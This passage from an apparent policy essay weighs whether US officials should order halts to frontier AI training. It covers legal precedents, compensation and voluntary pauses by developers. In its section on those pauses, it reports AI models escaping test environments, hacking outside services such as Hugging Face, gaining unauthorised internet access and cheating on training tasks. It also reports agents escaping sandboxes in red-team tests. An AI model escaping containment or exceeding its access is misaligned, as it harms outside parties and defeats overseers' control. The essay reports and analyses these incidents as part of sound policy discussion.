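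This favours quick jobs over thorough ones. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 21-day patch would halve that chance, and a 90-day redesign of the model's safeguards would cut it by four-fifths. Aiming for the patch reduces the risk by about 3.3 percentage points (0.65 × 5), while aiming for the redesign reduces it by 1.6 (0.20 × 8). The redesign would protect better, but the order probably won't last long enough for anyone to finish it.

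Those odds apply when the work has to happen while the developer has stopped, as with rebuilding an insecure training system. If the danger begins only when the model is finished, the defenders can also use the time left in the training run, and the net delay to the run matters more than the number of days the order is in force. If a patch needs 35 days and the run has 21 to go, the defenders are 14 days short. An order that lasts 28 days gains them 19, which is enough, so they succeed 65 per cent of the time. If officials wait until the run has 10 days to go, the defenders are 25 days short, and only the 180-day case gains them enough time. If the run has more than 35 days to go, the defenders don't need the order.

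For this patch and a typical 28-day order, a halt therefore makes a difference only if officials issue it when the run has 16 to 35 days left. They have to identify the danger early enough for the extra days to be enough, but if they issue the order too early, the developer has time to win in court and finish the run while the defenders are still working.

### What developers finished during their own pauses

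The best evidence of what can be done in a few weeks comes from voluntary pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations.

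The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how its engineers used the time to harden and attack their own research systems, put stronger barriers between those systems and the internet, and extend automatic monitoring to more of the training. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so some of the slowdown outlasted the pause.

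OpenAI restarted gradually. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Astra was the model OpenAI was preparing to release, and the first it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

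Two weeks of hardening did not fix everything. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the fix also protected other companies' software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

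A strict halt order could have prevented that test by forbidding OpenAI to run its models, which would have stopped the agents from attacking anything. Officials who want the developer to use the time well would have to exempt safety work, and the developer's lawyers could then dispute what qualifies.

Anthropic also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and software in which a model trains) for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company used that time to build a classifier that detects attempts to escape. Most of the paused training had resumed by 31 August. In April, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production environments for roughly a month to rebuild them. It found problems in over 10 per cent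 of these environments, ranging from broken tasks to tasks on which a model could cheat.

Securing the company's systems, including the weights, took longer. In early April Anthropic started a company-wide effort that reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but most teams didn't meet their targets until early summer. In November it was still finding weaknesses. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

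Investigations were slow as well. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July and was still analysing them a month later. OpenAI began a wider review of its models' behaviour after the July attack and was still working on it in late October. Neither company kept everything switched off until its investigation was complete, which suggests that investigators need logs and access more than they need a halt.

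| Work | Time it took | Chance that the illustrative order lasts long enough |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's repairs after the September escape | 11 days | 65% |
| OpenAI's first round of hardening, July–August | 14 days | 65% |
| Anthropic's rebuilding of its training environments | About a month | Between 20% and 65% |
| Anthropic's security work before its next model | At least six weeks | 20% |
| Anthropic's company-wide security effort | Two to three months | 20% |

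The table probably makes a halt order look more useful than it would be, because in every case the company wanted to do the work and had planned it with its own engineers. A developer that thinks an order is unjustified may spend the time on its lawsuit and preparing to restart. Officials could reduce this problem by promising to lift the halt once the company passes a particular security test, much as the talks over Fable 5 ended with a new classifier. But a company that expects a judge to lift the order next week has little reason to start a six-week repair.

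The companies also stopped much less than a halt order would. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both were slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says they paused the parts of their pipelines they couldn't trust, and suggests that Anthropic could release Fable 5.1 during this period because it had finished training the model earlier. A halt to one stage of the work can therefore take months to affect a company's releases, and it doesn't affect models that have already passed that stage.

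Outsiders can't easily check how much time any of these pauses gained. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, although the company told investors in a legal filing that it had delayed the model by more than a month. Officials would have the same trouble measuring an order's effect, because they would need to know when the developer would otherwise have finished. They could ask for the developer's schedule on the first day of the halt, before anyone has a reason to change it.

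### Laws, foreign agreements and "an extra year or two"

A month is too short for most public decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and the political system to Treebeard, who needs a full day to greet another tree. The federal shutdown bill was still in committee two months after the September alarm. An order might help if a bill had already passed one chamber and needed a final vote, but the halt would have to last until the new law took effect.

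A foreign agreement looks even harder to reach. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The two governments did take steps that month towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a modest measure they agreed to without anyone halting development. A halt might strengthen an American negotiator who could offer to extend it in exchange for a Chinese one, but a foreign government that reads the court filings will know the halt may end within weeks.

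Solving the alignment problem, or making a model reliably do what its developers intend, probably takes far more time than any court is likely to allow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used it for alignment research. Gaining one year would take more than eleven orders at 32 days each, and even the lucky 180-day case gains only 104 days.

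In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress for rules that slow AI development, but he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable." One rule would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working during each wait. Still, unlike a single order, a modest rule that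 applies to every model could produce roughly the time Amodei wants.

### What a month means at the current pace of progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

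At a slightly slower rate of one doubling every four months, 32 days is about a quarter of a doubling, so without the halt the developer's best model would have gone from ten-hour tasks to twelve-hour ones. If progress sped up to a doubling every two months, 32 days would be about half a doubling, from ten hours to about fourteen. At one doubling a month, it would be a full doubling.

So the same halt holds back more capability when progress is faster, but it doesn't give defenders more time. A hospital that needs 35 days to install a patch still needs 35 days, unless it can also use AI to work faster. The attackers' models improve more between the day someone finds a flaw and the day the hospital fixes it. Faster progress also leaves officials less time to notice a danger, test for it and write an order before the run ends.

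The current pace of AI progress is uncertain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even METR's expanded task set was nearly saturated, so METR needed longer tasks to measure stronger models. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help build their successors. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

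In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that more productive researchers had caused an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. He suggested that the company may instead have caught up after lagging, or trained an unusually large model, which brings future progress forward without speeding up later progress. If he was right, it would be a mistake to extrapolate from the jump, although METR's later finding suggests that AI's help has since become important.

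Forecasts of danger are usually too vague for a month to make a visible difference. Amodei feared in September that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A 32-day delay would shift that range to roughly 7 to 13 months. If the disaster never came, nobody could tell whether the order had prevented it. Officials should therefore judge an order by the work people completed during it, which could still make the month worthwhile.

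### Rivals that keep working

An order to one company delays the danger only until a rival reaches the same point. If the nearest rival is 30 days behind, a halt that sets the leader back by 104 days delays the first appearance of the dangerous capability by only 30. Capping the gain at 30 days lowers the mean in the worked example from 32 days to about 17 (0.35 × 7 + 0.45 × 19 + 0.20 × 30), because most of the original mean came from the 20% chance of a 104-day gain. The median stays at 19 days.

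American developers seem close together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical post, reports that Amodei's November essay called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding ability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". A company under a halt would have the same complaint, and its rivals could win its customers.

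Halting every American developer removes the domestic cap, at least until one of them wins in court, but it doesn't stop foreign developers. Amodei estimates that the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 32-day delay would use up 9 to 18 per cent of that lead, and a 104-day delay would use up 28 to 57 per cent. A president who cares about the race with China would find the longer delay hard to accept.

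The lead may be more secure than that. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes it is larger than Amodei says, particularly in terms of whether Chinese companies could push the frontier forward themselves. Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient. Chinese developers that learn by copying American models would also have less to copy during a halt. So a month's halt probably wouldn't hand the lead to China, but repeated halts or a long stay might.

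The value of the days gained depends on the danger officials fear. If they fear that a particular company's training system is insecure, a distant rival's progress does not reduce the value of fixing it. If they fear that anyone with a sufficiently capable model could attack power grids, the relevant date is when the first careless or hostile group gets one. A halt then helps only if defenders use the days to protect the grid, and that protection would be useful no matter who built the model.

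### Rushing before an expected order

Developers will react to the possibility of a halt as well as to the halt itself. A company that expects an order when its model reaches a certain stage has a reason to get past that stage sooner. It could start the run earlier, shorten the tests, release the model before officials finish studying it, or move the run to a data centre abroad. No developer is known to have rushed to beat an order, but the incentive is stronger now that the June order has shown that officials will act.

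Developers who fear a halt order may rush their runs, which could lose more time than the orders gain. Suppose officials halt one run in ten and gain 32 days each time, an average of 3.2 days per run. If fear of an order makes developers finish every run four days sooner, dangerous models arrive earlier on average than they would have without any orders. Developers may also save those four days by cutting testing, which is the easiest part of the schedule to shorten.

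A surprise order avoids some of this for the run it stops. But an order that will survive in court needs test results and written reasons, and the developer will usually know that government testers have its model. Officials could ask the developer to agree not to speed up or release anything during the tests, and a refusal would be useful evidence for a judge. Rushing is also less of a problem if officials use the power so rarely that no developer plans around it.

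### How confident officials need to be

An official can estimate how likely the danger must be to justify the order by comparing the damage it would prevent with what it would cost. Amodei thinks a swarm of misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the feared damage is $200 billion, a 21-day repair would prevent half of it, and the order has a 65 per cent chance of lasting long enough for the repair. If the danger is real, the order saves $65 billion on average. If the order costs $1.3 billion in all, it breaks even if she puts the chance that the danger is real at 2 per cent.

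That threshold is low because the invented disaster is so large, and almost any order would pass if officials could simply assert a large enough loss. The threshold rises under less generous assumptions. If the developer would probably have made the repair anyway, and the order raises the chance of finishing it in time by only 5 percentage points, the saving falls to $5 billion and she needs to be 26 per cent confident. If the repair takes 90 days and the developer would certainly not have made it without the order, the saving is $20 billion and the threshold is 6.5 per cent.

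The calculation also counts only the $1.3 billion cost and omits the effect on later orders. If an official acted whenever she put the chance of danger at 2 per cent, and her estimates were accurate, there would be no danger 49 times out of 50. Judges would trust her evidence less after each false alarm, so later orders would end sooner.

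## Costs to legitimacy, to later regulation and to the Treasury

The greatest harm from a halt order may be its effect on later orders, which the break-even example left out. This would mostly affect future officials with better evidence, so the official who signs today's order has little reason to consider it.

### Defeats that weaken the next order

When an appeals court or the Supreme Court rejects a halt order, it usually explains why, and lower courts have to follow its reasoning. If the court holds that a statute does not cover AI training, later officials can't use that statute to stop a training run, however strong their proof of danger.

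The eviction ban had consequences of this kind. In January 2022, less than five months after the Supreme Court ended the ban, the justices quoted that decision when they blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. The employer rule relied on a different statute, on workplace safety, and arguably had a stronger legal basis. In April 2022 a federal judge in Florida also cited the eviction case when she struck down the CDC's mask requirement on planes and trains. Requiring masks on a plane is much closer to ordinary disease control than stopping evictions, but the CDC had relied on the same 1944 statute for both. The courts might have ruled the same way without the eviction case, since judges who disliked one measure probably disliked the others.

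A defender of the order can rightly reply that if the Defense Production Act clearly doesn't cover training halts, a better-founded order under it would have lost too. But when the question is close, judges may read the statute more generously if the first order they see is a careful response to a real danger. Officials can also use an untested statute as a threat, as Hegseth did in February 2026, and they would lose that threat after a clear defeat.

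If the government loses in court over the meaning of a statute, Congress can change the statute, though that can take a very long time by the standards of AI. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration had no power over tobacco, and Congress granted that power in 2009.

Congress can't repair a First Amendment defeat in the same way. If the Supreme Court held that training a model is protected expression, the ruling would also limit any licensing law Congress later passed. How courts would rule is unclear. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

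Judges normally avoid constitutional questions if they can decide a case on the statute. The export statute makes that harder, because its limits on judicial review push developers towards constitutional claims. An official who chooses it because it is hard to challenge therefore also chooses the statute most likely to produce a free-speech precedent. She can reduce that risk by withdrawing the order before a court rules, as Lutnick did in June.

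### Michigan v. EPA and the Clean Power Plan

Judges who come to believe that an agency benefits from illegal rules while lawsuits continue may also suspend its next rule before anyone has to obey it. The standard example is the Supreme Court's treatment of two Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules.

In 2012 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule during the litigation, and most plants spent money to comply. On 29 June 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects EPA Rulemaking Process for Power Plant Emissions Standards* notes that the decision came after the main compliance deadline of 16 April and did not cancel the rule. The next day, an EPA official wrote on the EPA's blog that the agency was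 still on track to reduce the pollution, because most plants already complied or nearly did. EPA head Gina McCarthy made a similar point the following week, Bloomberg reported.

That October the EPA published the Clean Power Plan, a much larger rule to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to 32 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. The D.C. Circuit again refused to suspend the rule, and in January 2016 a group of states went to the Supreme Court. West Virginia and Texas' *Application by 29 States and State Agencies for Immediate Stay* begins its argument with *Michigan v. EPA* and the blog post. The states complained that the EPA had extracted "nearly $10 billion a year" from power plants before the Court could review the mercury rule, and that the D.C. Circuit had then left that rule in place, relying on the EPA's statement that most plants had complied. The government answered in the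 EPA's brief that the new plan was different because no plant had to cut its emissions before 2022.

On 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four. Its one-paragraph order, *West Virginia, et al. v. EPA, et al* (2016), gives no reasons, so for ten years outsiders could only guess whether the mercury rule had influenced the decision. In April 2026, The New York Times published internal memos from six justices in *Read the Supreme Court's Shadow Papers* (2026).

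The memos show that it mattered to Chief Justice Roberts, who led the push for a stay. He cited the blog post in his first memo as evidence of irreparable harm, and concluded that without a stay the EPA had carried out a programme the Court had found illegal. He returned to the mercury rule twice in his second memo. Justice Samuel Alito agreed entirely. His most pressing reason for a stay was that the Court's opinion would be "a mere postscript" if the industry complied before the Court ruled. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not mention the mercury rule. He thought the Court would grant a stay within four to six months anyway, and that it was fairer to do so at once. The published memos include nothing from Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, the other two votes for the stay.

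Roberts had other reasons too. He thought the plan was very unlikely to survive, and he cited an industry estimate that it could cost as much as $480 billion. He also quoted McCarthy telling the BBC that the EPA was "baking" the plan into the system. He would probably have voted for a stay even if the EPA had never published the blog post. But the challengers' weakest point was irreparable harm, since the deadlines were years away, and the mercury rule gave Roberts some of his best evidence of it. The EPA's remark therefore contributed to the stay. The vote was five to four, so one justice could have changed the result, but nobody can say whether the remark made that difference.

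Goffman (2026), who worked on the plan at the EPA, argues in *The Clean Power Plan "Shadow Papers"* that Roberts drew the wrong lesson. He points out that the justices had declined to hear any challenge to the mercury rule's actual pollution limits, and that companies normally have to comply with a rule while they contest it. Patton reports in *Supreme Court Rejects State Attorneys General Attack on Life-Saving Mercury Standards* that Roberts himself refused to suspend the mercury rule a few weeks after the Clean Power Plan stay. So even he didn't think early compliance justified suspending every contested rule.

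Legal commentators also disagree about how new the stay was. Baude (2026), in *The Non-Scandalous Clean Power Plan Memos*, sees it as something of a turning point for the Court's emergency rulings, though not a scandal. Executive Functions' *The NYT and the 'Shadow Papers'* responds to the New York Times's account by arguing that the Court had often decided very important issues through unexplained interim orders before 2016.

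The plan never took effect, and the dispute also produced a precedent. Reason's *Leaked Supreme Court Memos Reveal Why Court Stayed Clean Power Plan* (2026) notes that Roberts cited a 2014 ruling against an earlier EPA greenhouse gas rule to support his view of the statute. In 2022 the Court ruled against the plan in *West Virginia v. EPA*, now a leading case on the major questions doctrine. A developer fighting a halt order would certainly cite that decision.

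A similar reaction could make a later halt order much less useful. Suppose that one abuse makes judges suspicious, and the chances of an order lasting 7, 28 or 180 days change from 35, 45 and 20 per cent, as in the earlier worked example, to 60, 35 and 5 per cent. The mean time in force falls from 51 days to about 23. The first order would therefore halve the mean gain from the second, from 32 days to about 16, even if the second was fully justified.

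Officials can limit this damage by being careful about what they say. The justices did not treat officials' public remarks consistently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shadow Docket Memos Reveal Uneven Reliance on Officials' Remarks* (2026), but if an official boasts that an order achieved its purpose before any judge could rule, the next challenger can quote the remark. Judges may also become more patient after an honest and useful order. They seem to react more to signs that an agency is exploiting the delay than to bold action.

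### Compensation for a halted developer

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. For a long time, the usual assumption was that an illegal order did not count as a taking, because an official who acts without legal authority does not act for the government. The owner could seek an injunction but not money. The eviction ban has put that assumption in doubt.

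On 27 July 2021, a week before the second ban, Darby Development and other landlords sued for the rent they had lost under the first. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most money claims against the government, dismissed the suit in 2022 because the CDC had acted without authority. In August 2024 the Federal Circuit revived it by two votes to one. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist 2025), written for an apartment owners' association that backed the suit, explains the majority's reasoning in two steps.

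The majority agreed that the ban was illegal but found that the government could still be liable. The CDC had acted within the normal scope of its duties, relying on a good-faith reading of its statute, and Congress had never expressed an intent to rule out compensation. Because the ban stopped landlords from removing people who were living in their buildings without paying, the majority treated their claim as one for a physical taking, for which the government must pay whatever its reasons. Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Issues Important Takings Decision on Eviction Moratorium* calls the decision significant.

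Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, warning that the government might owe more than $50 billion. The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in June 2025. In the opinions attached to that order, *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), Dyk argued that the decision contradicted more than a century of Supreme Court rulings and would discourage legitimate programmes. Judge Raymond Chen thought the majority was right but that the Supreme Court should settle the question. The government considered asking it to, and requested an extension to 3 November in the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), but it filed no petition by then. The case went back to the Court of Federal Claims, where the landlords filed a new complaint in April 2026, according to Multifamily Dive. More than five years after they sued, no court is known to have decided what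 they are owed.

A developer with an idle data centre would have a weaker claim than the landlords, because the government would not be occupying its building or forcing it to let anyone else in. The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. The Supreme Court held that the owners were owed nothing, because the government had not taken possession of the mines. A developer could still claim a regulatory taking, for which a court weighs the owner's losses, its reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Owners rarely win such claims over a temporary restriction. They do better when the government takes over the property, so officials would take a much larger financial risk if they seized the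 data centre to run their own tests.

If the developer won, it would probably recover the rental value of what it could not use, but not the profits it might have made by launching first. Suppose it has 100,000 idle chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each. The lost rental value would be $6 million a day, or $168 million over a 28-day halt and about $1.1 billion over 180 days. At the worked example's mean of 51 days, the claim would be about $306 million. If the developer has a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected cost to the Treasury is about $61 million. The loss would be much smaller if the developer used the chips to serve customers during the halt.

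Under the *Darby* test, an official who sincerely believes that the statute covers AI exposes the government to a claim. Oddly, one who signs only to gain time could leave the developer with nothing, because she may have acted in bad faith. A court might avoid that result by treating the order as part of her ordinary duties whatever she believed.

Compensation mostly shifts the loss caused by the halt from the developer to the Treasury. That would be fairer to the developer, and a government that thinks three weeks of safety are worth billions should be willing to pay for the idle chips. But the money would usually come from a permanent federal fund for court judgments, not from the issuing agency's budget, so the prospect of paying does little to make officials careful.

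### What developers stop telling the government

Officials depend on developers for warnings. A company that sees a worrying test result can tell the government at once, repeat the test first, or stop running that kind of test. If an early warning could lead the government to shut down its product, the company has more reason to delay the warning or avoid the test.

The June order punished behaviour that officials want to encourage. Amazon had passed on its researcher's finding even though it had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Anthropic and other developers had repeatedly talked to the administration about their models' cyber risks before the order came. It suggests that developers will now have to be wary of creative uses of the law.

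There is no public evidence that the companies have become more secretive. After the June order, Anthropic promised to report more, and both it and OpenAI published accounts of their models' escapes later that summer. But those escapes had affected other companies, which made them hard to hide. The information most at risk is early test results on unfinished models, and outsiders can't tell how many of those a company withholds.

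Even a short delay in sharing results could matter. In the earlier example of a 35-day patch, a typical order came too late if the training run had fewer than 16 days left. Suppose a developer used to report results with 25 days left in the run. If its lawyers now spend ten days reviewing them first, officials get them with 15 days left, which is too late.

Officials could respond by making disclosure compulsory, but a company can comply with a reporting law and still avoid tests that might produce alarming results. American aviation regulators instead let pilots report their own safety mistakes to NASA rather than directly to the agency that can fine them, and NASA removes the pilots' names. An AI testing body could promise developers something similar, but the promise would be hard to keep if a report described an immediate danger.

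### False alarms

If officials halt a model that turns out to be harmless, people may be less willing to act on the next warning. The best measurements of this effect come from tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent, presumably because some residents had stopped taking shelter.

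A false AI alarm could have a smaller effect than a false tornado warning, because judges and security engineers can examine the evidence behind it, while a family hearing a siren usually can't. But the effect could also be larger. A town may get many tornado warnings, so people can learn that some are right, while halt orders would be so rare that one embarrassing mistake might define the public's view of them.

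AI developers have experienced a mild version of this. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still mention the episode when a company describes a new model as dangerous. The June order may become another example, because so many security experts publicly opposed it.

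A successful halt can also look like a false alarm. If utilities patch their software in time and no attack follows, many people will conclude that the danger was never real. Officials can partly protect themselves by publishing the flaw once it is fixed, so independent engineers can confirm it was serious. Confirming the danger is harder if the feared event was a model escaping human control during a training run that never finished.

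### Whether voters object

Political scientists disagree about whether voters punish presidents for acting without Congress. Reeves and Rogowski (2018), in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, ran three national survey experiments. Some people read that a president had achieved a policy through his own powers, and others read that he had achieved it through legislation. People reacted more negatively to the president who acted alone, and the penalty was largest among those who supported his goal. Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, ran five experiments and found that Americans judge unilateral action mainly by whether they like the policy and the president's party, and don't instinctively reject it.

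The two results can be reconciled, because a person can prefer that Congress act and still support a president who gets her the policy she wants. Neither team tested an order to stop AI work, and people may be less forgiving of a hypothetical president in a survey than of a real one in an emergency.

Many Americans seem to want the policy. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll that Politico reported in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents attacked outside systems. Six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half said development should pause. If Christenson and Kriner's findings hold here, a president who ordered a halt would therefore start with substantial support.

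That support might weaken once an order took effect. People can favour a pause in general but object when the government shuts off a tool they use at work. If a court then struck down the order, opponents could call it both disruptive and illegal, and some supporters would blame the president for choosing a method that failed. No known poll has measured support for a pause that a court would probably end within weeks.

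### The cost of doing nothing

The strongest reply to these objections is that inaction could also do harm. If a model caused blackouts in several states and it emerged that officials had known of the danger three weeks earlier, few people would credit them for staying within the limits of the Defense Production Act. Trust in the government would probably fall much further than it would after a lost lawsuit. Congress might then hurriedly grant broader powers than anyone would have proposed before the disaster, as it did with the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001.

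Officials also have political reasons to do too little. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, and estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. An official who worries only about her reputation would therefore wait too long, but the prospect of blame for inaction corrects some of that bias.

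The reply is convincing when the evidence is strong and the order would last long enough to prevent the harm. It is much weaker if the order would probably end before anyone could finish the repair. The government would then suffer both the disaster and a defeat in court, and critics could say it had wasted its only chance on a weak legal claim.

Officials who decide against an order can still warn the power companies, ask the developer in writing to pause, and send Congress the test results. If the developer refused and a disaster followed, there would be a record of the refusal. An order's advantage in legitimacy is only what it adds beyond these steps, so its defenders shouldn't measure that advantage against doing nothing.

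## Whether the argument encourages lawless executive action

Nothing in the five premises is specific to AI. An official convinced that a strike or a hostile newspaper will do grave harm within weeks can reason the same way. She signs an order under some statute, expects its targets to obey, and gets what she wants before a court rules. If slow courts justify a halt to AI training, they seem to justify her order too.

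Courts can overturn an order after an official issues it, but most officials also refrain from issuing orders they think the law forbids. The time-buying argument gives up this second restraint, because it implies that an official who expects to lose in court can sign the order anyway. Until a judge rules, the only limit on her is her own view of the emergency.

A president would rarely lack a statute to cite for such an order. Gross (2003) notes in *Chaos and Rules* that a Senate investigation in the 1970s found nearly 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force. With that many to choose from, a competent lawyer can find an arguable basis for many kinds of order.

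Gross also quotes Francis Biddle, the wartime attorney general, on President Roosevelt's 1942 order that allowed the Army to remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. Biddle wrote that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether the order was legal, but "probably a long meanwhile" would pass first, and the war had to go on. The Court took almost three years, and by then the government had confined about 120,000 people. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the justices upheld the removal, and on the same day they ruled that the government could not keep holding a citizen it accepted was loyal. An idle data centre is a trivial harm by comparison, but the argument for a legally doubtful halt order uses the same reasoning about the courts.

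The argument also depends on developers' willingness to obey doubtful orders, which regular use of such orders would weaken. Developers obey them partly because federal orders are usually lawful and the officials who sign them usually think so. If officials regularly signed orders they expected to lose in court, company lawyers would start to treat a government order as the start of a negotiation, and more companies would refuse to comply.

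A president needs lawyers to draft the order and a cabinet secretary to sign it, and the argument would mostly influence conscientious people in those jobs, who might otherwise have refused. One answer to this concern is that officials who want to abuse emergency powers don't need a theory. That is probably right about presidents themselves, since President Trump collected his emergency tariffs for a year without one.

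### The duty of faithful execution

The Constitution makes the president responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. In the steel case, Truman's lawyers cited this duty as a source of power, but Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the duty refutes the idea that the president is a lawmaker. In *Faithful Execution and Article II* (2019), Kent, Leib and Shugerman traced the phrase through centuries of English and colonial oaths and concluded that it required officers to act in good faith and stay within the powers of their office. On that reading, an official who believes that her statute covers AI fulfills the duty even if she expects to lose in court, but someone who signs only for the delay breaches it, even if a court upholds the order.

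Courts hardly ever enforce this duty on its own, so it depends on the people who advise the president. The most important are in the Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of Justice Department lawyers who review proposed executive orders for legality and whose opinions other agencies treat as binding. In 2004, former lawyers from the office published principles for it that warned against inventing merely plausible arguments for whatever the president wants to do, because he has to obey the law even when no court will check. The office should therefore look for the most likely meaning of a statute, while the time-buying argument requires only an arguable one. A lawyer who told the president that an order seemed illegal but that the lawsuit would take three weeks would in effect be advising him not to sign it.

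A president can ignore that advice. In 2011 President Obama rejected the office's view that bombing Libya for more than 60 days needed approval from Congress, and followed other government lawyers who disagreed. An agency can also sign its own order without asking the office. If the office gave an opinion on the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, it is not public.

### Locke, Jefferson and Lincoln

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) defends prerogative, a power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. He argues that legislatures are too slow and can't foresee every accident, and that sometimes a person has to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The same reasoning could justify an official's order to halt a training run that threatens the power grid. For Locke, it would hardly matter whether the official expected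 a judge to uphold the order, as long as the public benefited.

Locke also anticipated the objection. He repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors cite their actions as precedents. He offers little protection against this danger. He writes that when a ruler and the people disagree over prerogative, there is "no judge on earth" and the people can only appeal to heaven. In the United States, courts can settle such disputes, but under the time-buying argument officials should act before the courts can rule.

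Thomas Jefferson considered a question similar to that of an AI halt in an 1810 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*. He imagined that in 1805 the president could have bought Florida at a good price, but Congress had not approved the money and would not meet for three weeks. He thought that respect for the law, and the chance of getting the same result legally, were powerful reasons to wait. But if a hostile congressman could stall until the offer lapsed, he thought the president should buy and trust the country to forgive him. An official facing a three-week training run and a Congress about to leave for an election is in the second situation, because the chance to stop the run would pass before Congress acted.

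However, Jefferson's view would require more of her than the time-buying argument does. For Jefferson, an officer who goes beyond the law does so "at his own peril" and accepts the judgement of Congress and the public afterwards. She would have to tell Congress what she had done and why, as Jefferson did when he bought munitions without its approval, and could not rely on a strained reading of the Defense Production Act.

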